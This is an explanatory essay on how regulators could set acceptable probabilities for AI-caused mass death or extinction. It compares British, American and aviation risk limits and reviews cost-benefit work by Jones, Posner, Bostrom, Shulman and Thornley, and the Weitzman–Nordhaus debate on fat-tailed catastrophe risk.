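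The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set limits relative to the other risks people faced. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their added risk of fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes. At US accident rates at the time, the first goal limited each person's risk of prompt death to about 1 in 2 million a year.

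Aviation's limit looks much stricter. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this from experience. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, so one in 10 million per flight-hour was a reasonable target for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that total.

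The choice of unit also matters. If a single AI system has a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion per hour and runs for all 8,760 hours of a year, its yearly risk is about 1 in 114,000. A million copies with the same failure rate, also running all year, would cause almost nine catastrophes a year on average.

### The worked case

HSE's limit for 50 deaths can be extended by making the permitted frequency fall in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. The product of the two then stays the same:

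1/5,000 a year × 50 deaths = 0.01 deaths a year

Million-death limit: 0.01 ÷ 1 million = 1 in 100 million a year

Extinction limit: 0.01 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 800 billion a year, or roughly 1 in a trillion

The limits again differ by a factor of 8,000, because only deaths count. A regulator who considers extinction 100,000 times as bad as a million deaths would lower the second limit to 1 in 10 trillion.

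HSE's individual limit gives a very different answer. If the yearly probability of extinction is 1 in 10,000, everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in it, which is just within the limit for the public, even though the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. At 1 in a million, extinction would fall into the broadly acceptable band. The limit hardly restricts the smaller event. Its million victims could be anyone in the world, so an average person would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying if it happened, and its yearly probability could be 80% without breaking the limit.

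The two British limits are consistent at the scale for which HSE wrote them. If an accident would kill everyone in a fixed group of 100 neighbours, the individual limit permits it once in 10,000 years, and so does the 50-death limit when extended to 100 deaths. As the group grows, the societal limit tightens while the individual limit stays the same, so at 8 billion people the societal limit is 80 million times stricter. The individual limit only caps each person's risk, so if everyone in the world bears the same tolerable risk, the limit is met no matter how many people would die at once.

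Neither can simply be extended to extinction. The individual limit assumes that other people survive, so it doesn't account for the difference between one death and the end of humanity. It still works as an upper bound, because an AI system with an extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 a year would expose every member of the public to a risk that British practice rules out for the neighbours of a chemical plant. This bound may matter in practice. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the coming century, or roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times even this lax limit, though his estimate covers all AI systems together and includes outcomes other than extinction.

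The societal limit does depend on the number of deaths, but extending it to extinction means taking a political judgement about one stretch of the Thames and multiplying the number of victims by 160 million. The result also depends on the slope of the line. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have used a steeper one, on which ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Extending HSE's point along that slope would put the million-death limit at 1 in 2 trillion and the extinction limit at about 1 in 10^20. HSE itself also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", and if extinction is one of them, any limit taken from such a line would be too high.

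HSE values these graphs partly because they allow industrial accidents to be compared with natural disasters, and the same comparison is a useful check here. Ord estimates natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million a year. The extended British limit would require the risk from an AI system to be about 800,000 times lower than that. A regulator could instead borrow the American nuclear rule and allow each system a risk equal to 0.1% of the existing risk. For extinction, the limit would be 1 in a billion a year if the existing risk includes only natural causes. Wars, famines and pandemics have killed a million people or more about once a decade over the past century, so the same rule would set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an event of that size.

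| Rule | Limit for 1 million deaths (per year) | Limit for extinction (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| UK individual limit for the public | 8 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% of the existing risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| UK limit for 50 deaths, inverse proportion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 800 billion |
| UK limit for 50 deaths, steeper Dutch slope | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 10^20 |

The inverse-proportion row is the most defensible starting point for a million deaths, because it is no more lenient toward large accidents than British regulators are toward smaller ones. The 0.1% rule is too lenient at that scale, because it allows more risk from AI on the grounds that the world has handled wars and famines badly. *Acceptable Risk* finds the same fault in standards derived from past practice. For extinction, established practice supports a limit far below 1 in 10,000 but does not settle whether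 it should be 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion, and estimates may not be precise enough to distinguish the two.

### Whether the comparison holds for AI

All of these limits come from industries where engineers can describe how an accident would happen. The aviation figure started from a count of crashes. At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute asked experts from aviation, nuclear power and AI whether similar limits could work for frontier AI. Their summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists two obstacles besides AI's short record: the systems keep changing, and they can do many different things. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

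That reply is only partly convincing. Farmer proposed his line long before there was a useful record of reactor accidents, but reactor engineers could calculate how often a plant might fail from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and pipes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that AI developers have no comparable design to work from, because a model's internal workings come from training and nobody designs them. The nuclear precedent therefore shows that a regulator can choose a limit before there is a useful accident record, but it leaves open whether anyone could check that an AI system meets that limit.

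Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. Aircraft rules, for example, require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A regulator that copied only the one-in-a-billion limit would omit this requirement. AI developers cannot yet offer many such guarantees.

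*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply the aviation model to AI. It observes that no major AI framework states in measurable terms what risk is acceptable. Under its proposal, a public authority would set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Statistical tests would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to its internal workings. The paper demonstrates this on an automatic braking system and excludes hostile use. That exclusion works for brakes, which have a single function, but in the worked case it would leave out much of the danger, because a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be working exactly as built. A regulator also can't easily list the inputs in advance. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for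 systems whose abilities depend on how users prompt them and which tools they connect.

Both the benefits and the harms of AI extend much further than those of a chemical plant. The people of Canvey Island lived beside hazardous plants that served the whole country, but most of the country was outside the blast radius. Extinction would kill everyone and leave no engineers to learn from the accident, as aviation engineers have learned from crashes. But a system that speeds up medical research could also save more lives than any plant or airline, and HSE's tolerable band exists because people accept risks in return for benefits. Whether the risk is fair to people who never agreed to it is a separate question.

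Despite these differences, the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable applies to AI better than any of the numerical thresholds do. It requires comparing a system with a safeguard to the same system without it, which developers can often test, and it doesn't require an accident record. The duty would be demanding. A safeguard that removes a 1 in a billion chance of extinction saves eight lives in expectation, which is worth £16 million at £2 million a life, before the regulator gives any weight to future generations or to the requirement of gross disproportion.

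## Weighing the benefits of AI against the chance of catastrophe

British and American safety rules set upper limits on risk that don't depend on how useful an activity is. Under cost-benefit analysis, the acceptable risk rises with the benefit, so a system that cures most cancers could be allowed to pose more risk than one that writes advertisements.

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024, pp. 575–590) is the text to read first. It models how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. Sections 2 and 3 of the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), contain the model and its results.

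### The value of a statistical life, and Posner's collider

To compare deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life. This is the money people or governments give up to reduce a risk of death, divided by the reduction in probability. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers can ask people what they would pay or, as Shulman and Thornley explain, infer it from what people buy and the extra pay they get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

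Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, applied this method to the end of the world in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). One of his cases was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had examined, and thought extremely unlikely, an accident in which a collision sets off a chain reaction that destroys the Earth. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a critical review of the book, sets out Posner's calculation:

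- **Net benefit:** the collider is worth $250 million a year for ten years and costs $1.7 billion, which leaves about $400 million. Later sums count for 3% less with each year of delay.
- **Cost of extinction:** 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each, come to $600 trillion.
- **Expected loss:** a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of losing $600 trillion is worth $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years.

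The result is a loss of about $100 million, so the collider fails the test.

Posner's figure of $50,000 per life is hard to defend. He accepts a few million dollars per life for ordinary risks but cuts the value drastically when the probability of death is below 1 in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. The cut also has the strange result that an asteroid that kills everyone counts as a smaller loss than one that kills 1.5 billion people. The smaller disaster is likely enough that each life counts at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion. The asteroid that kills everyone is less likely, so each life counts at $50,000 and the total is only a fifth as much. At $2 million per life, the collider's expected loss would be about $20 billion.

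Other changes reverse the result. With a yearly probability of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider passes the cost-benefit test. With benefits of $200 million a year, it is barely worth building even if it poses no danger. Parson concludes that such a calculation is unlikely to make the decision much easier, though it forces people to ask what the research is worth to society. An AI regulator could likewise use one to make developers state and defend the benefits they expect.

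### How much risk faster growth could justify

In Jones's first model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% that Americans have been used to, but each year of use carries some chance of extinction. Society decides how many years to continue. One more year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life,

where the last term is a multiple of a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the multiple is roughly 6. With a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI costs 6% of consumption in expected lives and brings 10% in growth, so society should go ahead. With a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is 12% and society should never start. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

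As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth a larger multiple of consumption. With the 1% risk, society should stop when that multiple reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3.

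If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people will consume 55 times as much as today and the total risk of extinction will have reached 33%. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk is 2%.

The difference is so large because, when γ is above 1, money can improve a life only up to a point. When γ is 2, a year of life at c times today's American consumption has a value of 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and never more than 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of each year by only a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of that value.

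In a second model, society faces a single, immediate risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of three possible rewards.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years do not lose their value as people get richer. Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year, so the weight of future years falls by 2% annually. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. That gain would offset a 25% chance of losing the future, even if AI made no one richer, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

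But this compares adopting the AI with never having its medical benefits. If ordinary research or a later, safer system would halve the death rate anyway, adopting the AI now only makes people live longer sooner. Jones leaves this out, and says delaying may be best until safety work has lowered the risk. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10% of the population, and that people who think extinction is worse would want stricter cutoffs.

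Jones finds values of γ at or below 1 unappealing, because they make any risk short of certain extinction worth taking for infinite consumption. With the higher values, economic growth alone justifies a risk of a few per cent. Even the 1.9% in the bottom row is still large, at 190 times the yearly risk that British regulators let an industrial site impose on a member of the public.

### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

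The same method can show how much to spend on safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

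His baseline is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving modest weight to future generations raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

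Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, a 0.1% risk justifies no spending. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of AI safety work removes, so the simulations can only show how the best amount changes with different guesses about effectiveness.

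Governments spend far less than this on a comparable danger. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at asteroid defence, including NASA's successful mission to deflect an asteroid. Her generous estimate of American spending is $3 billion, and she estimates that it reduced the chance of an impact wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark for the same calculation is $7.5 million per life.

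Chevalier suggests several explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may struggle to judge small probabilities. Countries may also leave the expense to others, because a deflected asteroid protects everyone whether or not they paid. This last explanation fits the United States less well than the many governments that spend almost nothing, because the benefit to Americans alone would justify about ten times what the country spends. Low spending makes Jones's figures a poor forecast of what governments will pay, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is wrong, since governments can neglect a danger for decades.

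Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with more cautious assumptions. They consider a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, against catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. The package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. If it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $646 billion at $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for a full decade. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

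These choices are deliberately unfavourable to the package. With what they consider better estimates (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The weak point is the size of the reduction, which is their own judgement. Even on the unfavourable assumptions, though, the package breaks even with a reduction of about 0.06 points.

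Their argument also applies to increases in risk. A company whose AI system adds 0.1 percentage points to the decade's risk imposes the same $646 billion loss on Americans, even if its accounts show no such cost. Under cost-benefit analysis, the system should go ahead only if its benefits to Americans are worth at least that much.

Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when there are several dangers at once. Each protective programme may be worth its cost on its own, but paying for all of them could leave people so much poorer that the last ones are no longer worthwhile.

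### Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence

Bostrom (2013) gave enormous weight to future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves them out and asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

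His first model offers only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

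The 97% cutoff therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

A third option, launching later, changes the result much more. Safety research may lower the risk in the meantime, but people go on dying. In Bostrom's model, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r + ρ),

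where m₀ is today's death rate of 2.5% a year, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, r is the rate at which the AI risk falls and ρ is the discount rate on future years of life. The table works this out with and without his medium discount rate.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch below this risk, no discounting | Launch below this risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
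| 5% | 32% | 23% |
| 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. Without discounting, the best plan is to wait almost nine years, until the risk reaches 32%. Waiting another year would raise the chance of success from about 68.2% to 69.8%, a relative gain of 2.3%, but roughly the same share of people would die during that year. If researchers can halve the risk every year, it is worth waiting until it is close to 3%. Much of the apparent tolerance for risk therefore comes from assuming that waiting cannot make the launch safer.

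Diminishing returns matter less in Bostrom's models. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, which suggests that the thousandth extra year is worth less to them than the tenth. With the rate of diminishing returns he takes from health economics, the first model's cutoff falls only from 97% to about 93%. A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner.

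He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

Bostrom has told critics that the 97% is not meant as an acceptable level of risk. It is the risk below which launching raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions. The first model ignores fairness and diminishing returns. He writes in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

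Critics of the model object to a footnote that allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% about 1,400 years each then scores the same as a 97% chance of extinction. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the second, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that the lottery leaves people with very unequal lives. Both points are reasons to dislike the first option, but neither makes a 97% chance of extinction more acceptable.

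Another objection is that people alive today care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their grandchildren to have a future, or do not want the world to end. Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it is worth studying as part of a broader view. Even a small concession to the objection changes his numbers considerably. In the example that starts at 50%, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

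Critics also complain that Bostrom's main comparison gives too little weight to other routes to longer life. He does model a sharp fall in death rates before launch, and finds that it makes longer pauses worthwhile, especially for people who discount the future little. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Someone who expects ordinary medicine to add decades to life soon has much less reason to accept a dangerous launch.

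### The worked case

Suppose a licence for one AI system brings every person in the world a benefit worth $10,000 a year, and the regulator values each life at $10 million. The calculation for the two limits is short:

Extinction limit: $10,000 ÷ $10 million = 0.1% a year, or 1 in 1,000

Total benefit: 8 billion × $10,000 = $80 trillion a year

Loss from a million deaths: 1 million × $10 million = $10 trillion

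The benefit is eight times the loss from a million deaths, so the regulator would license the system even if it were certain to kill a million people every year. With a ratio of 8,000 between the limits, the limit for a million deaths would be 800%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the calculation sets no limit for the smaller event.

This can look like a good bargain to each person in advance. If anyone could be a victim, each person receives $10,000 and faces a 1 in 8,000 chance of death, a loss worth $1,250 at $10 million a life. But the regulator knows that a million people will die while the rest get the money. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses whether or not the winners compensate the losers, and nobody can compensate the dead. The risk to each person would also slightly exceed even the lax British limit on individual risk.

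The extinction limit has the same weakness. In expected deaths, a 0.1% annual chance of killing everyone equals killing 8 million people a year for certain. A regulator who would refuse to license those certain deaths can hardly use this calculation to defend a 0.1% limit.

The linear method also fails when risks are large. A person who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death will not accept $10 million for certain death. Posner thought that most people would want an enormous sum, perhaps billions of dollars, to play Russian roulette, The Harvard Crimson reported. At $10 million a life, the linear method gives less than $1.7 million for that one in six chance of death. Parson notes that the value of a life is typically constant only for risks below about 1 in 1,000, so the break-even figure of 0.1% is at the edge of the range where the method works.

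Jones's formula for γ = 2 shows how inaccurate the linear answer can be. The table is for an American who consumes $40,000 in each of their 40 remaining years.

| Benefit per person | Linear break-even chance of extinction | Break-even chance with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $1 million | 10% | 6% |
| $10 million | 100% | 13% |
| Unlimited | No limit | 14% |

The two methods give similar results when the benefits are small. As the benefits grow, however, the linear method eventually implies that $10 million per person would justify certain extinction, even though no one would survive to spend the money. The curved method avoids this result but still requires a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Weitzman's work on climate change also raises the worry that rare, extreme outcomes could dominate the calculation.

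Counting future lives makes the limit on extinction risk stricter but doesn't change the limit for the smaller event. If only people alive now benefit, and extinction would also prevent 4.5 billion future lives, the break-even chance of extinction falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600. With 100 billion future lives it is about 1 in 13,500, and with Bostrom's 10^16 it is about 1 in 1.25 billion.

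These lower figures depend on who receives the benefit. In Jones's first model, the size of the population cancels out because everyone who could lose their life also gains from growth. If the licence also gave every future person $10,000, the break-even chance would return to 0.1%. But later generations would probably get similar benefits from later systems, whatever the regulator decides this year. Most of the licence's added benefit therefore goes to people alive now, which makes the lower figures more reasonable.

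Very strict limits also sacrifice benefits. Suppose the same system has a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of causing extinction. The expected loss is 8,000 lives a year, or $80 billion, which is a thousandth of the benefit. Including 100 billion future lives raises this to about $1.1 trillion, still less than 2% of the benefit. Yet the British limit for 50 deaths, extended to extinction, would forbid this system. A regulator that refuses the licence gives up $80 trillion a year in benefits and should be able to justify that, for example by showing that the 1 in 1 million estimate is unreliable or that a safer system could soon provide most of the same benefits.

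## Checking whether extreme outcomes dominate the calculation

Jones and Posner each weighed a benefit against a single catastrophe. A full assessment of an AI system would cover a range of outcomes, from small accidents to extinction, and the analyst would have to decide where that range stops. The stopping point hardly matters if outcomes quickly become less likely as they get worse, but otherwise it can determine the result.

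A good starting point is Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, volume 91. Pages 6–12 contain the model and what he calls the "dismal theorem", and pages 12–15 discuss how to interpret it. Readers who want to avoid the mathematics can begin with his *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), which restates the argument mostly in words.

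### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, probabilities fall exponentially or faster. Adult height has a thin tail, so few people are over two metres tall and nobody reaches four. In a fat tail, probabilities fall more slowly, as a power of the outcome, so each doubling of the outcome divides the probability by about the same number.

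Weitzman compares two distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (normal distribution) | Fat tail (Pareto distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

At 12°C the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20 million. Evidence about moderate warming can't show which distribution is right, because the two agree in that range.

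### Weitzman's theorem

The 2009 model has two periods, the present and a time roughly two centuries ahead. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, after any damage, is C. Weitzman works with its logarithm, y = ln C, so y = 0 means consumption doesn't change and y = −2.3 means it falls by 90%.

He assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where γ is the same number as in Jones's models. When γ is 2, someone who has lost 90% of their consumption values the next unit 100 times as much as before. As consumption approaches zero, that value rises without limit and utility falls without limit.

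Weitzman then asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee the future one extra unit:

E[M] = β × ∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy

Here e^(−γy) is the value of the extra unit for a given y, f(y) is how probable that y is, and the integral adds up the products over all possible futures. The factor β reduces the total if people care less about later periods. If y has a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite:

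E[M] = β × e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

The term −γμ lowers the answer if people expect to be richer, and γ²s²/2 raises it to allow for uncertainty. The second term grows quickly as s increases. With γ = 2, μ = 0 and β = 1, the answer is 1.6 if s is 0.5 and about 66 million if s is 3. Someone who gives s a 99% chance of being 0.5 and a 1% chance of being 3 should therefore use an average of more than 650,000, almost all of which comes from the unlikely value.

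In practice nobody knows s, so analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman assumes that before seeing any data they give each value of s a weight of s^(−k), which makes very large values unlikely but never rules them out. Averaging the normal curve over every s that the data still allow produces a Student-t distribution:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² ÷ (n × v)]^(−(n + k)/2)

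The fraction measures how far y lies from the centre, relative to the variance v of the observations. The exponent sets how fast the probability falls, and it depends on the amount of data, n, and the strength of prior knowledge, k. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but with any finite amount the probability still falls only as a power of y, so the tail remains fat.

The result is infinite because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. If n + k is 20 and γ is 2, then between y = −10 and y = −100 the probability density falls by a factor of about 10^20, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of about 10^78. The integral is infinite however much data the analyst collects. Weitzman shows that this also happens with many other thin-tailed distributions if their spread is unknown.

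Taken literally, this implies that people should give up almost everything to protect the future. But the infinity comes entirely from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive. At y = −10, for example, an American who now consumes $40,000 a year would be living on less than $2 a year.

### The bound on the loss

Weitzman deals with this by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derives it from λ (lambda), a counterpart of the value of a statistical life for civilisation or life on Earth as a whole. If λ is 1,000, people would want 1% more consumption in return for accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance of the catastrophe. The formula is

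D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ − 1)),

which becomes D = 1/(1 + λ) when γ is 2. A λ of 100, roughly the usual value for one person's life, puts the minimum at about 1% of today's consumption. A λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%, so people have further to fall before they die.

Every answer is now finite but depends on λ, and nobody knows the right λ for the end of civilisation. For any fixed λ, enough data will eventually make the disaster negligible, but a large enough λ will make it dominate everything else, however much data we have.

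One of Weitzman's examples is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With γ = 2 and λ = 1,000, people should be willing to pay about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. In his model the share is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability, so it would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if λ were 10,000.

### Objections to the infinite loss

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited circumstances. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) adds a practical test. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a geological fault, based on an analysis that ignores earthquakes with a yearly probability below 1%. The planners repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance levels off,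 rare earthquakes may matter a lot, but a best policy exists. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this second case strong tail dominance and says nobody has yet found a convincing example, even in climate change.

His most memorable objection concerns an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero, people should pay the $10 trillion whether the chance of impact is 10^-10, 10^-20 or 10^-1,000,000, which hardly anyone would accept. The objection is decisive against unlimited losses, but it does not apply to Weitzman's bounded version. With γ = 2 and λ = 1,000, a probability of 10^-10 justifies spending only a ten-millionth of consumption.

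Nordhaus also checks whether real economic disasters have fat enough tails for the theorem to apply. If the probability density of very low consumption c falls as c^a, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as γ is less than a + 1. He examined ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, a was 4.2, so the theorem would apply only if γ were above 5, which is higher than economists normally find. But for falls of more than 70%, a was only about 2.4, so a γ of 3.4 would be enough. His data are also weak evidence about global catastrophes, because a collapsing country can get help from other countries, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world were collapsing.

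Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepts that the tail may be fat but limits the harm. In the simple model of *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as temperatures rise, but only up to some temperature. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The table uses his formulas with γ = 2 to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, which would be 1 without warming.

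| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C (83% of consumption lost) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C (91% lost) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C (94% lost) | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention, because it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes such as 3°C. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat is little help by itself in deciding how much to spend.

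### Which assumption produces the result

Antony Millner, then an economist at the London School of Economics, tests the criticisms one by one in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). One criticism is that people shouldn't necessarily send everything to the future just because the first unit sent has infinite value. Once they have sent some, the future can no longer be left with nothing, and further units are worth less. Millner agrees, but only if some of what people set aside is certain to survive the catastrophe. Climate policy only changes the odds, and he shows that the expected loss can then stay infinite under every policy, given plausible assumptions about damage and a γ above 1.5.

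Other critics doubt that the tail is fat. The fat tail comes partly from the s^(−k) weights, and another standard way of representing ignorance gives thin tails. Physics may also limit how much the Earth can warm by any given date. Millner replies that consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature. If γ is at least 1, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite, even without a fat tail.

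So the result depends mainly on letting utility fall without limit, and Millner sides with the critics on that point. He proposes a smooth utility function that stays finite at zero consumption, and cites a theorem that a choice between two policies then doesn't depend on sufficiently improbable events. This is only limited reassurance, because how improbable those events must be depends on the size of the worst loss, which is enormous on Bostrom's count of future lives.

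Millner also finds that Weitzman's formula, which measures the average welfare of whoever is alive, implicitly assumes that people go on living as consumption falls to nothing. In reality most would die. If the formula also counted how many people were left, the misery of the last survivors would weigh much less, and the expected loss would probably be finite. The main loss would then be the missing lives, and the regulator would again face Parfit's and Bostrom's question of whether possible people count.

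### Weitzman's replies

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He reads the infinity as a warning that uncertainty about extremes can outweigh the rest of a cost-benefit analysis. An analyst can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting the loss, but the result is still large and depends on where the cutoff or limit is set. In Pindyck's model, for example, raising the limit from 5°C to 15°C more than doubles the fat-tailed result and increases the thin-tailed one by a quarter.

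Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so if the function is unreliable for extreme losses, those models are too. Weitzman also rejects the suggestion that society can wait and correct course later, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years and 20% after 1,000.

The 2011 restatement moves the argument from the tail of the temperature distribution to the tail of the total loss. Weitzman compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast damage rises, and accepts that a fat temperature tail isn't enough on its own. In a leading climate model, which Nordhaus built, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. If that happened after two centuries of 2% growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% instead of 2%. With damage that mild, even a fat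 temperature tail hardly affects the result.

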